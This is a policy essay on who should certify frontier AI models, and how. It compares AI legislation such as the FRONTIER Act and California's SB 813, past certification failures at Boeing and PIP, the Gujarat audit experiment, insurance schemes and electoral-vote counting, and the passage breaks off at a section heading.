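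The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which developers can show that they comply with the Act, also asks signatories to have independent private evaluators assess their riskiest models. A signatory may go without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption is understandable in such a small field, but it means a shortage of evaluators relaxes the rule for all signatories.

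No US federal law requires an outside body to certify frontier models, and states have begun to set their own requirements. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state statutes the bill is meant to displace.

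California legislators introduced two measures on certifiers in 2025. Under SB 813, the state designates IVOs and developers choose whether to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Registration lets the state and the public identify auditors, so that people can complain about them, but it does not certify an auditor's competence as a licence would. California's Executive Order N-9-26 is weaker because an executive order can direct state agencies but does not impose duties on private developers as a statute can.

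Connecticut has opted for a pilot of up to five IVOs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, asked the governor to veto SB 5, the state's broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A small pilot seems sensible when nobody knows whether IVOs work. But five IVOs over a couple of years could show only whether the arrangement is practical, because catastrophes are too rare to show in that time which IVOs assessed the risks well.

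*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches for Congress to copy. The trade group's head, Matt Schruers, answered that companies need one consistent national standard. For certification, Fiefia's point is probably stronger now than it will be later, because nobody has run a scheme of this kind long enough to know which certifier to standardize on. However, a developer that had to satisfy ten certifiers would have to give ten sets of outsiders access to its secrets.

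### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Every such developer would have to publish a report with each new model, but only larger developers would need an outside certifier.

| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI spending over the same period | Outside check |
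|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus a licensed IVO's assessment of adequacy at least every six months |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending figure to belong to a tier. If Corvid had spent $14 billion in three years but earned only $3 billion, it would escape the adequacy assessment, even though a company that has spent that much on AI can probably build a very dangerous model whatever its revenue. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Since a given ability tends to become cheaper to train over time, developers may eventually build dangerous models while spending too little to meet the thresholds.

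A compliance auditor would need competence but no licence. The auditor and the IVO could both see unredacted records and speak to staff. A developer could forbid its auditor to take notes or copy documents, but it could restrict an IVO only through reasonable protocols narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer limited the IVO's access in any important way, the IVO would have to describe the limit in its report.

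To license an IVO, the government would have to find every element of the IVO's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level of safety. That standard is hard to meet while assessment methods are still experimental. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. If officials applied the standard so strictly that no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin, and even the largest developers would not need an adequacy assessment. That risk gives the government a reason to license mediocre applicants.

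To apply the bill's test of benefits against catastrophic risk, an IVO would have to estimate the probability and size of each. Suppose Rook would bring $40 billion in benefits, and a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and Rook passes. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected harm is $50 billion and Rook fails. No existing test can distinguish these two probabilities, so the verdict would depend on the judgment of whoever made the estimate.

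The benefits test also seems too lenient on very useful models. If Rook passes with $10 billion of expected harm, the definition does not require Corvid to add a $1 million safeguard that would halve that harm. A standard requiring every safeguard worth its cost would require this one, and an IVO could apply that standard without first adding up all of a model's benefits.

An unfavourable finding would not stop a release by itself. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would then give its opinion of the response. A developer that skipped these steps could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for releasing a model after an unfavourable opinion. To stop the model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issue an emergency order. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies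 close gaps earlier.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on a stated scale. A Secretary who took "present" literally could act against a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away. The drafters may not have intended such a broad power, and a developer would challenge it.

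#### Where the bill stands

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, had pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and add rules on containing models. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the bill.

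*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July text would bar them from imposing new duties on third-party auditing. Illinois could then probably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, and a large developer might need to satisfy both state and federal auditors. Trahan released an outline on 19 November but had not published the full text by the end of the month.

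The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both houses pass the FRONTIER Act before then, it must be reintroduced under a new number, and the certifier it describes may change again. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that different parties will control Congress and the White House, which makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

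### Two certifiers that failed

Governments have delegated certification for decades, and two well-documented disasters show how it can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

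After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of important hazards and had not passed them on. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these representatives said they had felt undue pressure.

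A panel of international aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. The FAA had the legal power to ask for the information it needed, but did not know what to ask about because the people who knew worked for Boeing. Doing more of the work inside the government would not have solved everything, since the House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals whom manufacturers pick for this work, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

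TÜV Rheinland, an outside firm based in Germany, certified the quality system of the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) under EU rules on medical devices. For years PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

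French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A British expert review found in 2012 that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. The Court of Justice held that EU rules had not generally required TÜV to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although a certifier had to act on any signs of a problem it had. TÜV could therefore have followed nearly all the rules and still missed a fraud that a single laboratory test would have exposed. The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

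Boeing's representatives had access and expertise but too large a stake in the result. TÜV was formally separate from PIP, but it looked mostly at what PIP had prepared for it. A frontier developer could similarly deceive an auditor by supplying a safer configuration of its model than the one customers use. The auditor could guard against this by testing the public version through ordinary customer accounts, at a time it chooses. It would also need records showing which version the developer uses internally, because customer accounts can't reach that version.

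### Matching access to the claim

Patients who saw a certified implant could reasonably assume that somebody had examined the implants. To prevent this kind of misunderstanding in AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor takes much of the developer's information on trust.
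- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential records and more contact with staff, so that it can check more of what the developer claims.
- AAL-3 requires enough access and independent checking to make serious deception by the developer unlikely.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even against a developer determined to deceive.

Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as achievable with current methods and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels depend partly on technical methods that don't exist yet. The levels measure how much confidence the evidence supports, not how safe the model is, so auditors may judge a model dangerous at AAL-2 and approve a safer one at AAL-1.

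The levels help a designer choose among the six bodies because each body's access limits the level it can honestly certify. A university centre that sees only what companies disclose cannot certify above AAL-1, and may not even reach that. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic probably came close to AAL-2. An IVO with the FRONTIER Act's access rights could reach AAL-2. An international body that policed an agreement between rival states would probably need AAL-4, which is another reason not to expect such a body soon.

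AAL-1 is often enough for a compliance certificate, but a claim that Rook cannot help an amateur build a weapon needs more assurance. The auditor must at least test Rook without its safeguards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether Rook lacks the ability or the safeguards are blocking it. PIP's certificate was the kind suited to a paperwork check, but patients relied on it as though someone had cut open an implant and inspected it.

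### Choosing a certifier for Corvid

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and a state government wants to use Rook in its public hospitals. Rook's developer, Corvid, has $3 billion in revenue, which makes it a large developer but not a very large one, so federal law requires only a compliance audit, which Rook passes. But the state wants to know whether Rook, with the safeguards it will have in the hospitals, could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

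The bill would stop the state from requiring new audits of all developers, but Trahan's office says that states would keep their own purchasing rules. The state can therefore make a certificate a condition of the contract. The state needs evidence at about AAL-2: tests of Rook with and without safeguards, interviews with the people who designed the safeguards, and a trial in which amateurs attempt harmless laboratory tasks with Rook's help.

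Corvid's board has too large a stake, and no international body exists. A university centre could run the laboratory trial well, but on its own it would see too little of Corvid's records. CAISI knows more about pathogens than any other candidate, but it takes part by agreement and might refuse to endorse a purchasing decision. A private auditor could do the work, but the state would have to judge its competence without help. That leaves a licensed IVO, whose methods and staff the federal government has already vetted.

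Corvid is not a very large developer, so the IVO's legal right of access would not apply. The hospital purchase contract would have to secure access by letting the state cancel if Corvid withheld records, staff or a version of the model without safeguards. This would give the IVO most of the power it has by law over very large developers, for as long as Corvid wanted the sale. The IVO could hire the university centre to run the laboratory trial while remaining responsible for the result, much as the FRONTIER Act allows. It could also ask CAISI to test Rook's knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

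The work might take about three months at METR's pace, and the hospitals would do without Rook in the meantime. If that seemed too long, the state could begin with uses that give nobody access to biological help, such as scheduling appointments, and ask for a certificate covering only those. If CAISI declined to take part and the IVO had no comparable experts, the IVO could still certify that Rook's safeguards worked as Corvid described. It would have to leave out any claim about biological weapons, and the state would need to decide whether to buy Rook without the assurance it had asked for.

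## Deciding who appoints and pays the certifier

A certifier can end up favouring a developer even without bribery. In most schemes the developer chooses its certifier, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, and each of these powers can influence the verdict.

### How the client's choice bends a verdict

The power to choose matters even if every certifier is honest. Corvid's model Rook offers $40 billion of benefits but could cause a $10 trillion disaster, so it passes the FRONTIER Act's test if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 250. Suppose five licensed IVOs would each study Rook in good faith and put that chance at 1 in 100, 1 in 150, 1 in 200, 1 in 300 and 1 in 500. Three would fail Rook and two would pass it. If Corvid can tell from their earlier work which IVO is the most optimistic, it can hire that one and pass, and the public will see only that IVO's verdict.

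Payment matters once the work begins. An assessment involves dozens of small decisions, such as whether a vague answer counts as dangerous help or whether an odd result justifies another week of testing. A certifier who would never falsify a score may still make these decisions in the client's favour, perhaps without noticing.

The developer then decides whether to renew the contract. Suppose a certifier has three clients and expects to make a profit of $2 million a year from each for five years, or $30 million in all. Its tests of Rook go badly. If it reports this plainly, there is a 60% chance that Corvid will replace it, costing it $10 million, so the expected cost is $6 million. If it gives Rook the benefit of the doubt, there is a 10% chance that someone will soon expose the error and all three clients will leave, so the expected cost is $3 million. Leniency would cost less on average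 until the chance of exposure reached 20%.

| Situation | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Three clients, and Corvid can drop the certifier | $6 million | $3 million |
| Ten clients, and Corvid can drop the certifier | $6 million | $10 million |
| Three clients, and Corvid cannot drop the certifier | Nothing | $3 million |

A certifier with ten clients has more to lose from a scandal than from one angry client. Frontier AI has few developers, so its certifiers will mostly be in the first row. Even a long client list is not complete protection. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients when it overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions for consulting. The partners who handled the account probably depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

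In the third row, the certifier loses nothing by being honest, so even a small chance that its leniency would be exposed makes leniency the worse choice. This would hold even if Corvid paid the certifier's fee, as long as Corvid had no say over whether the certifier stayed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay the certifier comes from factory pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator.

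An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification, yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

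The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
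- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the study, the engineers also re-checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both systems.

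Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while re-checks showed 59% over it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from attracting better auditors. The new system did not end false reporting, though, and a suspicious number of readings still fell just under the limit.

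About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

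The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when its auditor told the truth. Honest certification would likewise give AI developers little reason to improve if the law attached no consequence to an unfavourable verdict.

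Because the researchers made all the changes at once, they cannot say how much each one contributed. They suspect that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, higher fees would have given auditors more money to pocket or hand back to their clients, and without random assignment, auditors who wanted more work would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomized.

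### What carries over to AI

The lesson about choice and payment seems to apply fairly well here, because the auditors in Gujarat faced much the same decision as the certifier with three clients. The re-checks are harder to copy. Half of those in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit, and each produced a number that the researchers could compare with the auditor's. No test can show which of two IVOs has the better estimate of Rook's chance of disaster, so a bonus for matching the second IVO would mainly reward the first for guessing what the second would think.

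Some parts of an AI assessment are more like a pollution reading, because a second team can repeat a fixed test, count how many forbidden requests a model refuses, or check the logs to see whether a test took place. A scheme could reward accuracy on these parts, allowing for random variation in the model's answers, and pay a flat fee for the judgments based on them.

The economist David Rahman suggested another approach in a 2012 theoretical paper. Whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something, then sees whether the inspector reports the change. Duflo and colleagues thought re-checks were a good substitute for this in Gujarat. For AI, Rahman's method may work better than re-checks. A government could apply it by giving IVOs test models with a built-in danger. But the certifier must not know which model is the test, which is hard to arrange if it also interviews the developer's staff.

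### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Bond ratings are closer to AI assessments than pollution readings are, because they too are expert judgments about rare events. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P followed in 1974.

In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond's credit quality was weak.

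Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. Two 2011 studies summarized by Duflo and colleagues give more reason for concern. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams within one agency that both assessed complex bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

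Investors could in principle go back to paying for ratings, but this would not work for an AI safety certificate, which should be free for anyone to read. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to a smaller reform, which was to charge for their work up front. An agency would then earn something from a review even if the issuer disliked the result and went elsewhere, but it would still have a reason to please the issuer because it would want to rate the issuer's next bond.

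### What current laws and bills require

Recent AI laws and bills, much like Cuomo's approach, let the developer pay but forbid it to pay for a particular result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California law that creates voluntary IVOs. The governor signed the law on 9 September. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment must not depend on the findings. The state must also consider whether the company controls the IVO and whether the IVO depends on the company for its operations or management.

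California's other new law on auditors, AB 1405, was enacted the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, auditors may not evaluate their own prior work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. More broadly, they may not conduct an audit if any financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

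The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would set different rules for its two outside checks. For the annual compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. For the adequacy assessment by an IVO, the bill sets no rule on fees and leaves conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations.

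| Check | Fees | Ties | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, voluntary IVO | Market rates, whatever the result | No control by the company or dependence on it for operations | The developer, if it wants an IVO at all |
| AB 1405, registered auditor | No interest likely to impair objectivity | No review of the auditor's own work, and a 12-month bar on former responsible staff | The audited company |
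| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Allowed, whatever the result | No financial interest in either direction | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Left to regulations | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry | The developer |

These rules would stop the crudest abuses, such as a developer offering a bonus for a favourable report or hiring an auditor that owns its shares. But in the three-client example, none of the certifier's payments depended on the result, and honesty still cost it $6 million. That cost came from the chance of losing the next contract, which the developer still awards under all these rules.

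In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to pay for an honest audit, so the phrase "reasonable market rates" in SB 813 may not ensure that fees cover a proper assessment. If companies mainly want a certificate, competition may push the fee down to the cost of issuing one. California's regulators could treat a suspiciously low fee as unreasonable, but they would first need to know what a proper assessment costs.

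AB 1405's 12-month bar would do little about the engineer who wrote Corvid's pathogen quiz, joined its certifier and had to judge the quiz a year later, because the bar would have just expired. It also applies only to people who have left the company, so it would not affect an auditor who hoped to work there next. The ban on reviewing one's own work is hard to interpret. It clearly covers a firm that designed a company's controls and then audits them. It might also cover a firm checking whether its own recommendations had worked, in which case an auditor could never do a proper follow-up.

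Regulators are unlikely to apply AB 1405's broader rule about impaired objectivity to an auditor's hope of being hired again. The rule could in theory cover it, but almost every auditor has that hope, so this reading would ban nearly all paid audits.

The FRONTIER Act's rules on payment are oddly less extensive for the deeper assessment, even though an IVO's judgment about adequacy leaves far more room for leniency than a check of whether Corvid ran its tests. Regulations may fill this gap. The Commerce Department could perhaps forbid a developer to dismiss its IVO mid-term. It probably could not appoint the IVO itself without a change to the bill, which requires the developer to "retain" one.

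The bill protects an IVO's report better than an auditor's. The IVO must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer cannot suppress an unfavorable report by firing the IVO after reading it. The compliance auditor's report goes to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. A developer that learned early that its audit was going badly might try to end the contract before the auditor finished the report.

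The accountant Jim Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill lacks "truly independent verification". Anthropic's own proposal for regulation has the same weakness, because the developer would choose the evaluator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes the company's proposal that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator could also publish its disagreements with the developer's risk report, which is valuable.

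### Letting someone else choose or pay

The option closest to the Gujarat system is for a regulator to assign each developer a licensed certifier, collect a fixed fee from the developer and pass it to the certifier. The developer could no longer choose a lenient certifier, and the certifier could not raise its price by threatening a bad report. In the example with five IVOs, Rook's chance of passing would fall from near certainty to 40%.

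A developer could fairly object that random assignment would make its certificate depend on luck. If honest experts disagree this much, a lottery makes their disagreement harder to exploit but doesn't resolve it. The regulator could assign two IVOs and make them explain any difference, but this would roughly double the cost and give more people access to the developer's secrets. The developer should be able to reject an IVO for a stated reason, such as close ties to a rival. One or two rejections seems a sensible limit, because unlimited rejections would let the developer choose its certifier by elimination.

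Developers could pay for assessments through a pooled fund without needing a regulator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. A company with $19 billion to $100 billion of such spending would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie consider comparable to what a large listed company pays its auditors.

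This would break the link between one developer's verdict and one assessor's income. The industry as a whole would still pay, and the biggest spender, which might supply a third of the money, could threaten to leave if it disliked several reports in a row. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the first money, which would be a quick way to start but would give an industry body early influence. A compulsory contribution would be safer but would require a law.

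Compulsory rotation is easier to introduce, because the developer can keep choosing and paying the certifier. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend it, citing the United Kingdom's rules for listed companies. But Gujarat already barred audit firms from working at the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and false reporting was still common. Rotation limits how long a certifier can profit from pleasing one client, but the client can still choose another lenient certifier next time, and a certifier can still build a reputation for leniency to attract other clients.

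Rotation also wastes auditors' knowledge of their clients. An auditor in Gujarat needed about a day for each visit, whereas METR's study at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. For AI, a single three-year term with no early dismissal or renewal might work. That would remove most of the $6 million cost of honesty even if Corvid paid the fee, although Corvid would still have chosen the certifier initially.

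Public funding would free certifiers from relying on clients, but politicians could cut their budget after an unwelcome report. Taxpayers may also object to paying for the assessment of some of the world's richest companies. A levy on developers would address this objection. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers pay registration fees to cover the cost of running the register, and Congress could extend those fees to assessments. Donations also avoid reliance on clients and have helped fill the funding gap so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable to support a whole profession.

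### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would instead rely on compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would have to judge how dangerous a model was before setting a price, and would lose its own money if it judged badly. The developer could still shop around for the cheapest insurer, but the most lenient one would take on the largest expected losses. Licensed IVOs would not face such losses because of their immunity under the FRONTIER Act.

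Suppose Rook has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm that Corvid would have to pay for. An insurer needs about $100 million a year in premiums to cover this. If it believes the chance is 1 in 1,000, it might charge $15 million and lose $85 million a year on average. This gives the insurer a strong reason to hire good assessors and listen to them.

However, the careless insurer would collect its $15 million in 99 years out of 100, and the manager who sold the policy might retire before anything went wrong. Insurers handle rare disasters better when they have long records of them, as they do for storms, but frontier AI has no such record.

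An insurer also can't lose more than its capital. A $20 billion disaster would ruin an insurer worth $20 billion, and a $10 trillion disaster would cost it no more, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. It would also ignore harm that no court would make the developer pay for. Koivula and Tlaie support insurance as a long-term aim, but think that it would need strong liability laws and that AI's global risks are much harder to insure than car accidents.

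Catastrophe bonds could ensure that at least some of the money existed. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors buy the bond and a separate company holds their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a regular return, but they can lose their money if a defined catastrophe happens. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a developer's licence. The cover would still be limited to the size of the bond, and the contract would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely before one had ever happened.

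Compulsory insurance can be a powerful gatekeeper. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get it, Iran's exports fell sharply. That was the intended result of outside pressure, but insurers can also withdraw for their own reasons. Some have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, although specialist insurers and start-ups are starting to cover them.

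If no insurer would cover a frontier model, a duty to insure would amount to a ban. Some people might welcome that as a sign that the model was too dangerous to release, although insurers also avoid risks they don't know how to price. A government that wanted the model anyway would probably have to promise to cover the largest losses itself, which would give the insurer less reason to be careful about them.

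### When there are hardly any assessors

All these arrangements need qualified assessors, including insurance, since an insurer would have to hire them too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposed regulatory plan and finds that the plan describes the override of state laws in far more detail than the assessor institutions it depends on. The institute concludes that most of what would make the plan work has yet to be built.

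In the experiment's first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on. If frontier AI had only three competent IVOs, it would be hard to revoke any licence. Random assignment would also be less of a surprise than in Gujarat, because a developer could cultivate good relations with all three in advance.

A shortage of IVOs has one advantage, at least where assessments are compulsory. An IVO that Corvid drops could soon find another developer that needs one, so it would lose much less than $6 million by being honest. Scarce IVOs could also charge more, and a fixed fee would then protect developers as well as the public. The advantage is weaker under a voluntary law such as SB 813, because a developer that finds every IVO too strict can go without one.

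Because there are so few IVOs, long single terms seem more practical than frequent rotation. The developer could pay its fees through a regulator, and part of the money could fund training for new assessors. A public body could make the appointments from the start, even if it had only two or three candidates at first, because a developer used to choosing its own certifier is unlikely to give up that power later.

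For the state hospitals that want to buy Rook, most of this is possible without a new law. The state can hire the IVO itself and ask Corvid to reimburse a fixed fee, whatever the verdict. Corvid could object to an IVO with ties to a competitor, but could not propose one itself. The state would have some bias too, especially if its hospitals were short of staff and eager to start using Rook. Its health department should leave the choice to officials who are not responsible for getting Rook into the hospitals.

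## Taking discretion away from the certifier

Rules on appointment and pay give a certifier less reason to be lenient, but they don't limit its discretion. Two honest certifiers can still reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence on Corvid's model Rook. A scheme can narrow that discretion by stating in advance which facts oblige the certifier to sign and which oblige it to refuse. Lawyers call this a ministerial duty, meaning that an official must perform a set act once set conditions hold, whatever the official thinks of it.

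The clearest legal model is the count of electoral votes for US president, because the person presiding may be a candidate.

### The count in Congress

Each state's voters choose electors in November, the electors vote for president in December, and Congress counts their votes on 6 January. The vice president presides over the count as President of the Senate. In January 1961 that was Richard Nixon, who had lost the election to John F. Kennedy and had to deal with a dispute over Hawaii's votes. He settled it in Kennedy's favour and insisted that nobody treat this as a precedent, according to *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"* (Sunstein, 2023).

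The Twelfth Amendment is vague about who decides such disputes. The President of the Senate shall "open all the certificates and the votes shall then be counted", but the amendment doesn't specify who counts them or who chooses if a state sends two certificates. Justice Joseph Story complained in 1833 that the drafters seemed to have assumed no question could arise. In the election of 1876, three states each sent rival certificates, and Congress could not agree on which to count. It referred the dispute to a special commission, which was so unpopular that Congress spent the next decade looking for a better procedure.

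The result was the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which encouraged states to settle disputes before they reached Congress. If a state settled a dispute under laws it had passed before election day, and did so at least six days before the electors met, Congress had to accept its decision. Justia, a legal database, reproduces the rule as it stood until 2022. The deadline became known as the safe-harbour date, a term unrelated to the safe harbours that protect companies from lawsuits. Other parts of the Act were weaker. One senator and one representative could together force a debate on any state's votes, and the text left unclear whether Congress could reject a certificate it believed was fraudulent.

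After losing the 2020 election, Donald Trump tried to persuade his vice president, Mike Pence, to withhold some of Joe Biden's votes during the count. Pence refused, and some of Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, as Goldstein (2023) recounts in *The Ministerial Role of the President of the Senate*. Congress then rewrote the rules in the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022:

- The presiding officer has "solely ministerial duties" and no power to settle disputes over certificates or votes alone.
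- Each state's governor, or another executive whom state law named before election day, must certify the electors at least six days before they meet. The certificate is conclusive in Congress, but Justia shows an important exception: a certificate that a court orders before the electors meet replaces any other.
- A candidate who challenges a certificate in federal court gets a panel of three judges and a fast route to the Supreme Court. PolicyRisk's *Title 3, §5* explains that the aim is a final decision by the day before the electors meet.
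- An objection in Congress needs the signatures of a fifth of each house, which means 20 senators and 87 representatives. The U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* allows only two grounds, that the state did not lawfully certify the electors or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given" (because of a bribe, for instance). Both houses must then agree to the objection.

A conclusive certificate can be wrong. During the debates on the 1887 Act, one congressman accepted that Congress would have to count a state's only certificate even if every member knew that the certified electors had lost. Sunstein finds this jarring but explains the reasoning, which is that the remedy for fraud has to come from the state because members of Congress are too partisan to provide it. Under the 2022 rules, the courts can also correct a certificate, but they must do so early.

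Some scholars doubt that the reform binds anyone. *Congressional Meddling in Presidential Elections* (Lawson and Beermann, 2023) argues, in reply to Sunstein, that it is unconstitutional. Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that one Congress cannot bind the next, although he hopes later Congresses will follow the rules voluntarily. A safety framework has the same weakness if the developer that must obey it can also rewrite it.

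### A county board that refused to sign

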